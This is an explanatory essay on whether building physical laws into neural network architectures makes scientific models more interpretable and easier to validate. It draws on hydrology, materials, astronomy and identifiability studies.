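# Does building physics into a neural network's architecture make it easier to interpret and to validate?

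## How is physics built into a network's architecture?

A physics-guided neural network is a machine-learning model that combines data with established physics, such as a conservation law or the equations of a simulator. Researchers use these models to forecast rivers, predict the stress in stretched rubber or the drag on particles in a fluid, and simulate pendulums and molecules. Many designers claim benefits beyond accuracy, arguing that if parts of a model represent physical quantities, a person can interpret the trained model and check those parts against known physics. How far this holds depends on where in the model the physics is built in.

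A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of nodes. A node takes the values of the nodes in the layer before it, multiplies each by its own number (a weight), adds a constant (a bias) and passes the sum through a simple curve, the activation function. A whole layer therefore computes

z₁ = f(w₁ z₀ + b₁),

where z₀ holds the incoming values, w₁ the weights, b₁ the biases and f the activation function. Several such layers in a row can approximate almost any relation between inputs and outputs.

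Training is the search for good weights and biases. A program compares the network's outputs with measured values and combines the errors into one number, called the training objective or loss. This is usually the average squared difference. The program then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times.

Nothing in this procedure ties a weight to a physical quantity. In *A new family of Constitutive Artificial Neural Networks towards automated model discovery*, Linka and Kuhl (2022) describe a very small network that predicts the stress in a material from its stretch, with two layers of two nodes between input and output. It has 13 weights and biases, and its formula for stress is a sum of nonlinear functions applied to other nonlinear functions. Swapping the two nodes in a layer, along with their weights and biases, leaves the predictions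 unchanged. Linka and Kuhl conclude that these weights have no clear physical interpretation.

Rivers and lakes also need a memory, because today's flow depends on last month's snow. The usual network for such series is the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of internal numbers, its memory cells, from one time step to the next. In the original version

c(t) = c(t−1) + f(x(t), h(t−1)),

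where c holds the memory cells, x is the new input (today's weather, say), h is the network's output from the step before and f is a learned function. Later versions add further gates, which are learned numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the memory to keep. A memory cell looks rather like a store of water, since it fills, persists and empties, but it has no unit. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable, learnable, regionalized process-based models*, point out that one can correlate the cells with physical stores, without any guarantee of what they mean.

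### Training data, penalties and structure

Physical knowledge can enter a neural network through its training data, its training objective or its design. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, a review of 212 studies on monitoring the condition of machines, distinguish these routes by their effect on the set of functions the network can represent. Training data favour the functions that fit them, and the objective guides the search, but neither changes the set. Building a physical law into the design shrinks the set, so that training can no longer reach a function that breaks that law.

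The mildest way to add physics to a network is to train it first on the output of a physical simulator and then adjust it with a few real observations. In their survey *Integrating Scientific Knowledge with Machine Learning for Engineering and Environmental Systems*, Willard, Jia and colleagues (2020) describe a lake-temperature network that needed fewer real observations when trained this way, even when the simulator ran with the wrong parameters. A network trained this way is still no easier to interpret than any other.

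A physics penalty is a term in the training objective that discourages violations of a law:

loss = error on the data + γ × violation of the law.

For lakes, the violation might be how much the predicted density of water exceeds that of the water beneath it. The factor γ sets how heavily training penalizes a violation. Willard and colleagues stress that such a term is a weak constraint and doesn't guarantee that the model obeys the law, because training will end with a small violation if that improves the fit enough.

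Physics is built into a network when the model's structure fixes a law or quantity, so that training cannot remove it. In *Discovering uncertainty* (2025), a paper on networks for materials, the constraints hold "regardless of the model weights".

Willard and colleagues sort the field into four classes: physics in the loss function, in the starting weights (through simulated data), in the architecture, and hybrids of a physical model with a learned one. Their table lists interpretability as a possible benefit only for architecture. Wang and Yu (2021), in *Physics-Guided Deep Learning for Dynamical Systems*, use a similar scheme but give networks that respect symmetries a class of their own. These lists describe what each method might achieve, and there is less evidence that the methods achieve it. Braun and colleagues count poor interpretability among the limitations of purely data-driven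 models and conclude that claims of progress on some of those limitations lack sufficient support.

### A river basin as one bucket

A river basin reduced to a single bucket of water makes the difference concrete. Rain fills the bucket, evaporation and outflow empty it, and the outflow is proportional to the content:

storage change = rain − evaporation − outflow

outflow = storage / k

Storage is in millimetres of water spread over the basin, flows are in millimetres per day, and k is in days. With 100 mm in the bucket and k = 20 days, 5 mm runs out in a day. If 10 mm of rain falls and 3 mm evaporates on the same day, the bucket ends at 102 mm. The modeller has fixed both equations, and weather records supply the rain and an estimate of the evaporation. Training sets only k, by comparing the outflow with the measured river flow.

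Now take an ordinary network with one memory node and no activation function:

new storage = a × storage + b × (rain − evaporation)

outflow = c × storage

Training here fits three numbers, a, b and c. It may well end with a = 0.9 and c = 0.2, which describes a bucket that loses a tenth of its content each day while sending a fifth of it down the river. The node also has no fixed unit, because if the bucket starts empty, doubling b and halving c doubles the "storage" and leaves every outflow the same. The water balance requires b = 1 and a = 1 − c. Once the modeller imposes both, only c remains free, it equals 1/k, and the node holds millimetres of water. A physics penalty would leave all three numbers free and increase the training loss when they violate the water balance.

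Real designs differ in where they build in physics and in how much of the model has a name and a unit. An inner quantity is a value inside a model that its designers have given a physical name. The bucket's inner quantities are storage and k.

### Named middle layers

The most direct approach reserves a layer in the middle of the network for a known quantity:

inputs → ordinary layers → named quantity → further layers → output

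In *Physics-guided Design and Learning of Neural Networks for Predicting Drag Force* (2019), for example, middle layers represent the pressure and velocity of the fluid around a particle. Later layers represent the pressure and shear parts of the force, which add up to the drag.

The architecture alone cannot give such a layer physical meaning, because ten nodes can carry any ten numbers. The drag network's training objective therefore includes terms that pull the middle layers towards values from a detailed simulation. The pressures, velocities and force components have names and units, but the layers that compute them from the positions of neighbouring particles remain an ordinary network.

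A named layer can also be built to satisfy a rule. Willard and colleagues describe a lake model that builds a monotonic relation into the structure around an intermediate physical variable. Earlier work had enforced relations of this kind with a penalty. The structure guarantees that the relation holds, even if the variable's value is wrong.

### A single energy

Another design gives the network one output, an energy, and obtains everything else by differentiation:

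force = −(change in energy) / (change in position)

Software can differentiate a network exactly, so this costs little. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, apply it to mechanics. Their network receives positions q and momenta p and returns one number H, and Hamilton's equations turn H into motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

Along this motion, H changes at the rate (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q), which is zero. The predicted motion therefore conserves H for any setting of the weights, apart from small errors in the numerical integration. It does so even when the real system loses energy to friction.

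Training compares only the derivatives of H with measured rates of change, so H plus any constant fits equally well. H and the forces derived from it have names and units, but the layers between the positions and H are ordinary network layers. *Learning Hamiltonian Dynamics at Scale* (2025) describes a variant with one network for kinetic energy and another for potential energy, which gives two named quantities instead of one.

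The same idea works for solids. Linka and Kuhl train a network to represent the free energy ψ that a deformed material stores, and differentiate it with respect to the deformation F to get the stress, P = ∂ψ/∂F. The network learns one energy instead of nine separate stress components, and the model then automatically satisfies the second law of thermodynamics for elastic materials.

### Conservation laws and symmetries

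A structure can also guarantee a law without a named energy or pressure. The mass-conserving LSTM of Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turns the memory cells into stores of some conserved quantity, such as water. At each step the input gate splits the incoming mass among the cells in shares that add up to one. A redistribution step moves mass between cells without changing the total. An output gate then removes a fraction of each cell, and what leaves as output also disappears from the store. The result is the water balance,

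change in total storage = input − output.

Suppose two cells hold 40 and 60 mm of water, 10 mm of rain is split 70 to 30 between them, and nothing moves from cell to cell. They now hold 47 and 63 mm. Output gates of 0.10 and 0.02 release 4.70 and 1.26 mm, which leaves 104.04 mm. That is exactly the initial 100 mm plus the 10 mm of rain minus the 5.96 mm released. The gate values come from ordinary learned formulas, but the water stored and released would still add up to 110 mm for any gate values between 0 and 1.

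The guarantee covers only the total mass. Both cells hold millimetres of water, but nothing in the structure makes one of them snow and the other groundwater. Hoedt and colleagues also note that a cell can learn to collect excess mass that never reaches the output. In a river model without a separate exit for evaporation, the evaporated water would have to collect in such a cell. *Using Machine Learning to Discover Parsimonious and Physically-Interpretable Representations of Catchment-Scale Rainfall-Runoff* (2024) uses a smaller related unit, the mass-conserving perceptron, which adds an explicit loss gate to a single store and so comes close to the one-bucket model.

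Symmetries are built in differently, usually through the inputs. For example, the energy stored in a deformed piece of rubber must not change when the piece is rotated. Linka and Kuhl therefore compute the network's inputs from the product C = FᵀF instead of using the deformation F directly. A rotation Q of the deformed body changes F to QF but leaves C the same, because (QF)ᵀ(QF) = FᵀQᵀQF = FᵀF. For a material with the same properties in all directions, they reduce C to three numbers that don't depend on the choice of axes, or two if the volume cannot change. Any network that takes these inputs respects the symmetry, even a completely opaque one, so building in a symmetry rules out impossible answers without adding a named part to the inside of the model.

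### Simulators with learned parameters

A hybrid model joins a physical simulator and a neural network and trains them together. In the version most common in hydrology, the network supplies the simulator's parameters:

parameters = network(basin properties, weather); river flow = simulator(parameters, weather)

Feng and colleagues use HBV, a simple bucket model with five stores: snowpack, liquid water in the snow, soil water, and an upper and a lower underground zone. One outflow from the upper zone is a fixed fraction, 1/k, of its content, as in the one-bucket example. An LSTM takes a basin's weather, topography, soil, land cover and geology as input and outputs the HBV parameters. The team trained the combined model on river flow from 671 basins in the United States, without measured parameter values, since most of the parameters have none.

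Nearly every quantity in the simulator has a name and a unit, which is the design's main attraction. The trained model outputs soil moisture, snow and evaporation without having been trained on measurements of them; such quantities are called untrained variables. The LSTM that produces the parameters remains opaque. *Update hydrological states or meteorological forcings?* (2025) likewise describes the LSTM as determining the parameters and HBV as representing the physical equations.

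The equations restrict the model less when its parameters can vary more freely. Feng and colleagues let one or two parameters take a new value every day, partly to mimic the seasonal effect of vegetation. If k in the one-bucket model could also change daily, the rule outflow = storage / k would restrict very little, because some value of k would produce almost any outflow the bucket could supply. The water balance would still hold, but k would be an ordinary network output with a physical name. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (2025) describes a global model that runs 16 HBV components side by side in each basin to represent differences within it, so a single soil moisture value for a basin summarises 16 stores.

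The network may instead supply a missing term, which Wang and Yu write as prediction = simulator output + network output. The network output has the same unit as the prediction, but no physical meaning beyond the simulator's error. Willard and colleagues warn that one cannot impose physical laws on it, because it represents errors, not physical quantities. Such corrections are the oldest and most common hybrids in their survey, which is probably why they list accuracy as the only benefit of hybrids. Feng and colleagues, who use the network to supply parameters, claim interpretable outputs as a main advantage.

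### Weights as physical constants

In the last design the weights themselves are physical constants. Linka and Kuhl build a network whose nodes compute the terms of classical formulas for rubber. If training leaves only the simplest term, the stored energy is

ψ = w₁ w₂ (I₁ − 3),

where I₁ is one of the numbers that measure deformation independently of the axes. The century-old practice of the field writes the same energy as ½ μ (I₁ − 3), with μ the shear modulus, the stiffness against a change of shape. So μ = 2 w₁ w₂. If the product of the weights is 0.2 megapascals, the modulus is 0.4. Only the product has a meaning, since doubling one weight and halving the other changes nothing, and Linka and Kuhl accordingly count the pair as one parameter. Their version for rubber has eight such terms and twelve independent parameters, all non-negative, and no ordinary network remains. The model can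 represent only combinations of the terms its designers put in.

Bi and Abhayapala (2024), in *Point Neuron Learning*, do the same for sound. Each node is a virtual point source. Its biases are the coordinates of the source, its weight is the strength, and the sound pressure at a point x is the sum

pressure(x) = Σ strength × wave from that source to x.

Each term in the network's sum solves the wave equation, and a sum of solutions is also a solution, so the network obeys the equation whatever values training finds. In a test on a simulated room with reflecting walls and five real sources, the network used 25 virtual sources at the lowest frequency and 465 at the highest. Each bias in the model is the position of a virtual source, which need not correspond to a real one.

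## What would "more interpretable" and "easier to validate" mean here?

Surveys of physics-guided networks mention the gain in interpretability mostly in passing. Willard and colleagues call it an "added bonus" of building physics into the architecture, and expect named quantities inside a network to help specialists understand what it has learned. Wang and Yu come closer to an argument, saying that architectures with built-in physics have guaranteed properties "and hence" are more interpretable. But this doesn't follow, because even an opaque network can obey a symmetry exactly, as the rubber models do with rotation.

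Wang and Yu do report one check of what the parts of such a network do. Turbulent-Flow Net predicts turbulent flow with three encoders, subnetworks meant to handle eddies of different sizes, and a shared decoder that combines their results. They switched off two encoders at a time and looked at the flow predicted with the remaining one. Each encoder produced structures of a different scale, as intended. This only loosely supports the encoders' labels, because a visual comparison can't show whether the network separates large and small eddies at the right size.

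Checks like this are uncommon. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that many researchers call their models interpretable without defining the word or justifying the claim. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined and often treated as a single property. In *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) observe that people often regard interpretability as something they know when they see it, and that a feeling of understanding need not be real understanding.

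### Senses of transparency

Lipton separates several meanings of being able to see how a model works. A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation from its inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. The one-bucket river model is simulatable because anyone can track its 100 mm of water from day to day on paper. Decomposability is less demanding because it requires an intuitive explanation for each input, parameter and calculation, even if the whole model is too big to follow. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee this in advance for deep networks.

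In a hybrid river model, the simulator is decomposable but the LSTM is not, and nobody could work through the whole model by hand.

Lipton also warns against trusting decomposability too far. In a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency. He notes that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with a huge number of inputs, so the type of model is a poor guide to transparency.

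Creel's *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, a philosophical analysis of scientific software, instead distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing the rule by which a program turns inputs into outputs. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that rule, and run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. Creel argues that a person can have any one of these without the others. Cosmologists knew well what two standard software packages were supposed to compute, for example, but found coding errors only when they compared the results of the two. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics and corrupt the data of a single run, which knowing the code wouldn't reveal.

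One can inspect every weight in an ordinary neural network and trace how each node responds to a given input. But the network lacks functional transparency, meaning that nobody can state the rule that the trained weights implement. Building physics into the architecture is mainly an attempt to supply that rule.

Built-in physics may reveal only part of the rule a model follows. Creel discusses climate models, which programmers often repair with kludges, local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical motivation. A climate model can appear to follow a tidy algorithm while its kludges change what it computes. The same risk arises when a neural network adds a correction to a simulator or changes the simulator's parameters every day. Someone who reads only the simulator's equations will misjudge the rule that the whole model follows.

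### The link to the world

Understanding a model is different from understanding the thing it models. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to understanding the real phenomenon is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to it. One of her examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which uses two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. A coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind, and the board ends up segregated. The rules are clear, but for years nobody had evidence that such preferences drive real people to move, so the model explained only how segregation could come about.

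Sullivan then compares two neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies melanoma from photographs of skin. It can add to doctors' understanding because they have long known how a mole's appearance relates to cancer. The other guesses sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Its makers presented it as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but it relied partly on grooming and profile-picture conventions, which have nothing to do with those hormones.

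Some of this evidence comes with the physical names. For example, decades of soil research support the equations around a node called "soil moisture". But that research provides no evidence about the value that training produces in the node, and this gap causes most of the difficulty.

Other philosophers have questioned whether link uncertainty is the right diagnosis. Meskhidze, in *Beyond Classification and Prediction*, accepts that the link matters but argues that a well-established link is not enough. A network may rely on an accidental correlation instead, and without some transparency nobody can tell. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, argues that machine-learning models already have empirical grounding, but that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the dependencies a model has found. On that view, built-in physics helps by supplying a candidate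 mechanism, which researchers must then test.

### Four claims about an inner quantity

Designers who call an inner quantity "more interpretable" can mean at least four things, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest, with the bucket's storage as the example.

1. Naming: the quantity has a physical name and a unit. The storage is in millimetres of water.
2. Accuracy: its value matches the real quantity. When the model's storage is 100 mm, the basin really holds about 100 mm of water that can drain to the river.
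3. Dependence: the model's output depends on the quantity as physics says. With k = 20 days, another 10 mm in the bucket adds 0.5 mm a day to the river.
4. Diagnosis: if the model is wrong, some inner quantity takes a value that a knowledgeable person would recognise as wrong.

Anyone can check the naming claim by reading the model's equations, but checking accuracy requires something to compare with, which is often unavailable. In *MasconCube*, for example, Fanti and Izzo (2025) represent an asteroid as a grid of 100 × 100 × 100 point masses, discard the points outside its known shape, and adjust the remaining masses until their combined Newtonian attraction matches the gravity measured around the body. They call the model physically interpretable because every trained parameter is the mass at a known place, as a fraction of the total.

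But gravity outside a body doesn't determine how the mass inside it is arranged, as Fanti and Izzo stress. A solid ball and a hollow one with the same radius and total mass attract a spacecraft equally. Fanti and Izzo report that training from different random starting values gives similar models. This shows that the procedure is stable, but a stable procedure could still settle on the same wrong interior every time. To test accuracy, they built nine simulated asteroids with interiors they chose, some layered and some hollow. They placed the true masses off the model's grid so that the model couldn't succeed just because its grid matched the true layout. The same test can't be done on a real asteroid, because its true interior isn't known.

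Whether an internal value is accurate is separate from whether the output depends on it as intended. The bucket's outflow always equals storage divided by k, even when the storage is wrong. A drag network might compute the right pressures in its middle layer but turn them into the wrong force.

The diagnosis claim is the one that would make validation easier. Lipton recounts a medical example in which reading a model exposed a problem. The model predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, so a test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed it. But if doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, asthma patients would have lost the care that kept their risk low.

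The example worked because every doctor has a firm expectation about asthma. Wetzel and colleagues write more generally that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept one already has in mind, and very difficult to find one without an initial idea. An engineer who knows that a rubber has a shear modulus near 0.4 megapascals will notice a fitted value of 40. Few people have equally firm expectations about the water held in the lower underground zone of a particular basin. Even a firm expectation doesn't help if the flexible parts of the model can compensate for an error and leave every named value looking reasonable.

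### Does a physics penalty help? Two cases from astronomy

Meskhidze compares two uses of physics-guided networks and concludes that building physics into the architecture can make a network more interpretable, but putting it in the training objective does not. She judges interpretability mainly by Creel's functional transparency.

Meskhidze's first case is the solar termination shock, a boundary about 100 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, where the solar wind drops abruptly from supersonic to subsonic speed. In 2023 Moschou and colleagues trained a network on data from a conventional gas simulator. Training penalized errors on these data, violations of the gas equations, and violations of the initial and boundary conditions. The network also estimated an unknown parameter in the equations, the effective polytropic index, which stands in for the heating of the gas. The team compared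 this estimate with the simulator's value and wrote that such a network can discover the underlying physics from data. Meskhidze remarks that the discovery consists of one parameter in an equation that the team had supplied.

She then considers why someone might call this network more interpretable than an ordinary one. It may need fewer nodes, but a network with tens of thousands of nodes would still be unreadable at a tenth of the size. Someone might also say that the network now works by the gas equations, but to know that, they would have to know how training weighs the penalties against the data, which the developers did not clearly understand. The terms of the objective can differ by several orders of magnitude, which makes it hard for training to reach a unique solution.

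A detail in *Beyond Data-Driven* (2026), a review of such networks, strengthens her case. Networks have trouble reproducing a sudden jump, so Moschou and colleagues weighted the equation penalty by

λ = 1 / (1 + ε (|∇·u| − ∇·u)),

where u is the gas velocity, ∇·u is positive where the gas expands and negative where it is compressed, and ε sets the strength of the effect. In expanding gas the bracket is zero and λ = 1. In gas with ∇·u = −10 and ε = 1, λ is 1/21, so the penalty has less than 5% of its usual weight. The objective therefore enforces the gas equations least in the shock itself, the feature that the team wanted to study.

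None of this worries Meskhidze much, because she regards the network as a fast substitute for the simulator, and anyone who wants an explanation can go back to the simulator.

The second case is gravity near asteroids. The usual formula, a sum of functions called spherical harmonics, can diverge close to an irregular body, where a landing spacecraft needs it. Martin and Schaub developed a network for this purpose over three papers, and *The Physics-Informed Neural Network Gravity Model* (2023) presents the third generation. The network takes a position and returns the gravitational potential U, from which software computes the acceleration, −∇U. Meskhidze recounts that they rearranged the layers to help training converge, rescaled the output so that the weak field far from the asteroid also counted, and combined the network with a simple analytic gravity model. She argues that this repeated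 control over the design makes the network more likely to conform to the physics. That matters here because the analytic formulas fail close to the surface, so they can't serve as a backup there.

She is right about penalties, which don't name any node or show how the network reaches its answers. But the shock network did contain one readable number, the polytropic index, which has a physical meaning. The team compared its value with the true value in the simulator, so they tested whether that number was accurate as well as giving it a name.

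The half about architecture is weaker, partly because the two cases don't divide as neatly as she suggests. Meskhidze describes the relation between potential and acceleration as a term in the loss, and so do Martin and Schaub. Their formula, however, is

loss = average of |−∇U − a|²,

where a is the acceleration in the training data. This is an ordinary data error, and the network has no way to produce an acceleration except through U. Whatever the weights, the result is a conservative field, in which a spacecraft that returns to its starting point has neither gained nor lost energy from gravity. That is built-in physics, of the same kind as in a Hamiltonian network. The second generation then did add further constraints to the loss, so the case that is supposed to favour architecture relies on penalties too.

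The guarantee from the built-in part is also limited. In empty space a gravitational potential must satisfy Laplace's equation, ∇²U = 0, but the output of a general network isn't guaranteed to. A violation would amount to gravity from mass that isn't there. The potential of Fanti and Izzo's point masses satisfies the equation everywhere outside the asteroid, because the potential of each mass does.

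Most of the later changes to the gravity network did not give any of its internal parts a physical name. Martin and Schaub present them as fixes for failures such as extrapolation error and numerical instability. Their finished network has 2,211 parameters and an average error of 0.30% in their comparison of gravity models. Both figures are impressively small, but the network is still far too large for a person to follow. Meskhidze concedes that some of the changes would be possible in an ordinary network. Repeatedly fixing failures gives developers good reason for confidence, but that confidence comes from testing. The analytic model better supports Meskhidze's view, because wherever it provides most of the answer, we know which formula is being used.

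The two cases also differ in their goals, in whether a simulator is available as a fallback, and in how often the researchers redesigned the network. Any of these could explain the difference she sees, so comparing the two cases can't isolate the effect of architecture.

### Guarantees are not evidence

Making a model transparent and validating it against the world are separate tasks. Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that the standard for both rises when errors would have worse consequences. An opaque network can pass demanding tests that a fully readable one fails.

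Researchers can validate a physics-guided model by comparing its predictions with observations from conditions unlike the training data, such as a drought. They can also compare the quantities it calculates internally with instrument readings. Where instruments can't measure those quantities, they can test the model on a simulation in which they know the true values. They can also change an input and see whether the output responds as physics requires, or check whether the predictions obey a physical law.

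These checks test different claims, so a long list of them can be less thorough than it looks. Fanti and Izzo compare their trained models with the simulated asteroids in four ways: maps of internal density, spherical harmonic coefficients, accelerations at several altitudes, and the paths of simulated spacecraft. Only the density maps test the masses inside the asteroid. The other three test the gravitational field outside it, which a model with the wrong interior could reproduce.

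Checking a model against a law tells us nothing about what it has learned if the law is part of its structure. A mass-conserving LSTM cannot fail a mass-balance test, even before training and however poor its predictions are. Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds that the model is good, after the test = odds before × P(pass if good) / P(pass if bad).

If 90% of good ordinary networks and 30% of bad ones would pass a mass-balance test, a pass triples the odds that an ordinary network is good. A correctly coded mass-conserving network always passes, whether it is good or bad, so a pass leaves the odds unchanged. The test can still catch errors in the code that implements the design.

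A physics penalty causes a milder version of the same problem, because training has already pushed the model towards passing the check. Wang and Yu describe this for turbulent flow. The velocity field of an incompressible fluid should have zero divergence, and a penalty on divergence reduces it. But too strong a penalty can also smooth away the small eddies and make the predictions worse, so low divergence doesn't show that the predicted flow is right.

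The guarantee is still useful because it rules out a class of impossible answers, even in conditions that the training data didn't cover and where nobody has tested the model. It doesn't establish that the law applies to the system being modeled. For example, a Hamiltonian network that conserves energy would be wrong for a system that loses energy to friction.

A conservation law can also move an error to a place where someone could find it. Suppose a basin receives 1,000 mm of rain a year, of which 500 mm runs off in the river and 500 mm evaporates, but the rain gauges catch only 900 mm. Storage hardly changes over many years, so if training can adjust the evaporation but not the rain, a model that conserves water and matches the river must put evaporation at 400 mm, which is 20% too low. Only measuring evaporation would reveal the error, because the water balance closes perfectly and 400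 mm is an unremarkable value. An ordinary network could match the river just as well without containing any evaporation figure to check. If training could also adjust the rain, any combination in which rain exceeds evaporation by 500 mm would give the right annual flow, a simple case of what hydrologists call equifinality.

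## How can a model predict well while its inner quantities are wrong?

Models that combine named quantities with a neural network can predict well while those quantities are wrong. This happens in several ways, some of them hard to notice. The model that matches the river's flow but gets the evaporation wrong is one example.

### A named term and a free network

Suppose the force y of a spring depends on its stretch x, and a modeller writes

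y = θx + g(x),

where θ is the stiffness and g is a neural network that makes up for whatever the simple spring law leaves out. Let the true law be y = 2x + 0.5x². Training may end with θ = 2 and g(x) = 0.5x², which is right. It may also end with θ = 5 and g(x) = 0.5x² − 3x. At x = 2 the right model gives 4 + 2 = 6 and the wrong one gives 10 − 4 = 6, and they agree at every other x as well. Even a stiffness of −40 would fit. More data can't help, because the measurements only ever show the sum.

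An inner quantity is identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely, given the form of the model. Loman, Browning and Baker (2026), in *Structural functional identifiability and model discovery in differential equation models*, distinguish structural from practical identifiability. A quantity is structurally identifiable if unlimited, noise-free data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the finite, noisy data actually available can do so. The stiffness is not structurally identifiable, so the problem is in the equations.

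Loman and colleagues prove a general version of the spring example for models of change over time. They consider a variable whose rate of change is a learned function of that variable plus a known formula with an unknown parameter. The learned function can compensate for any change in the parameter, even with error-free measurements of the variable. A network trained on the whole rate of change, with no physics in it, would learn exactly as much, so they write that in such cases the hybrid form "contributes no mechanistic knowledge at all".

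A lot depends on what the network takes as input. One of their examples is an oscillator with acceleration

f(X) − kX − cV,

where X is position, V is velocity, k is the stiffness, c is the friction and f is the learned function. Because f depends only on position, it can offset any change in k but can't imitate a force that depends on velocity. Measurements of position and velocity therefore determine c and leave k free. The same model contains one parameter worth reading and one that means nothing, and the quality of the fit doesn't reveal which is which. If f also took velocity as an input, c would be lost too.

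Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, simulated a substance that promotes its own production and decays at a constant rate d. They then fitted three models to the same simulated measurements. One model contained the exact production curve, another contained its formula with unknown constants, and the third used a small neural network instead of the formula. All three matched the data equally well. To test whether the data determined d, they fixed it at a series of values and refitted everything else each time. The two models with a formula fitted clearly worse when d was away from its best value. The model with the network fitted almost equally well across a broad range of decay rates, and repeated training produced a wide variety of production curves.

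The loss isn't always so severe. When Loman and Baker added a second substance to the model and measured both, replacing the formula with a network caused little loss. In a model of an insect population, with eggs, larvae and adults, the loss was large. Modellers have no general rule for predicting how much loss a flexible part will cause, so they have to check each case.

### Equifinality

Hydrologists had this problem long before they used neural networks. Beven (2006), in *A Manifesto for the Equifinality Thesis*, argues that modellers should take seriously the possibility that many models represent a river basin acceptably. In modelling, equifinality means that different inner quantities can reproduce the same observations equally well. The word had already been used by geomorphologists, who study landforms, to mean that similar landforms can result from different histories, so you can't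 tell from a valley's shape alone how it formed.

"Equally well" is a looser standard here than in the spring example, where the predictions were identical. Rain and river gauge readings and the model's equations all contain errors, so a modeller has no good grounds for rejecting a model that fits slightly worse than the best one. Beven adds that which model appears to fit best can change with the calibration data. Models also tend to grow faster than the evidence for them, because testing an idea about a process means adding that process and its parameters, often without new measurements that could determine those parameters.

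A model can predict precisely even when its parameters are poorly determined, and neural networks worsen this old problem. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (2026) recounts a 2007 survey of seventeen systems-biology models that experts had built without neural networks. In all seventeen, some parameters affected the output by many orders of magnitude more than others did, so data on the output barely constrain the weak ones.

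### A measured total and its unmeasured parts

Water returns from land to the air in three ways. Plants release it through their leaves (transpiration), it evaporates from the soil, and it evaporates from wet leaves before reaching the ground. The sum is evapotranspiration:

evapotranspiration = transpiration + soil evaporation + evaporation from wet leaves

Global data sets exist for total evaporation from land, but not for the share that is transpiration. A model that attributes 600 of 1,000 mm to transpiration can match the total as well as one that attributes 300 mm to it. The two models would predict different responses to drought, because plants and bare soil react differently to it.

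*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) measures how large such a disagreement can be in H2CM, a hybrid model of the global water and carbon cycles. Its neural networks supply the parameters, which physical equations turn into stores and flows. Training compares the results with eight kinds of observation, including total evapotranspiration, runoff, snow, changes in water storage and the carbon that plants take up. Transpiration is an untrained variable, since none of the eight measures it.

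The team first trained ten copies of the model in the usual way, from different random starting weights. Across these copies, transpiration's share of total evapotranspiration differed by at most 0.031. The team then trained ten more copies, and at each step also moved every copy away from those closest to it in average transpiration, but only in directions that, to a first approximation, left the error on the observations unchanged. Across these ten, the share differed by up to 0.491. In a place with 1,000 mm of evapotranspiration a year, the range in transpiration grows from 31 mm to 491 mm.

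The push did not worsen the fit. The median test error was 1.876 with the push and 1.919 without it, and the worst pushed copy did better than the worst ordinary one. The average total evapotranspiration stayed in about the same range, so training had redistributed the water among the three parts. An existing method produced a still wider range, 0.621, but its worst copies fitted the observations slightly worse than the worst ordinary copy. Gikalo and colleagues count a spread as equifinality only if every copy fits as well as the ordinary ones. All these figures are averages over three repetitions.

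The study covers one model and one inner quantity. It doesn't establish which split is correct, and field measurements of transpiration might rule out the extremes. But the true range may be wider than 0.491, because each copy moves away only from its nearest neighbours.

Training a model several times from random starting weights is a common way to estimate its uncertainty, but here it understated the range by a factor of about sixteen, probably because the same architecture, data and training procedure lead to similar solutions even when others exist. Loman and Baker similarly warn that if repeated training gives different functions, the data don't determine the function, but that agreement between runs is only weak evidence that they do, because the architecture or training procedure may be unable to produce other functions that fit. The same caution applies to the asteroid models that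 came out alike from different random starts.

### A quantity under another scale

A layer can hold the wrong numbers even if it is the only route from input to output. Suppose a node must pass on a quantity O. It can hold any function h(O) that gives different outputs for different values of O, because the later layers can undo h. If the node holds 3O + 7, they can subtract 7 and divide by 3.

Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, saw this happen. They trained a network to decide whether two moving observers had recorded the same event. The network reduces each observer's measurements of time and position to a single number and compares the two numbers. In special relativity, observers disagree about times and distances but agree on the spacetime interval, s² = −t² + x² + y² + z². After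 training, Wetzel, Melko and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the single node and found roughly

88 s² − 60.

The network had found the right quantity, but the node's value is 28 when the interval is 1. The scale and offset are arbitrary because the later part of the network uses only the difference between two such values, multiplied by a trained weight. In a similar experiment with orbiting particles, the node's value was about −403 times the angular momentum.

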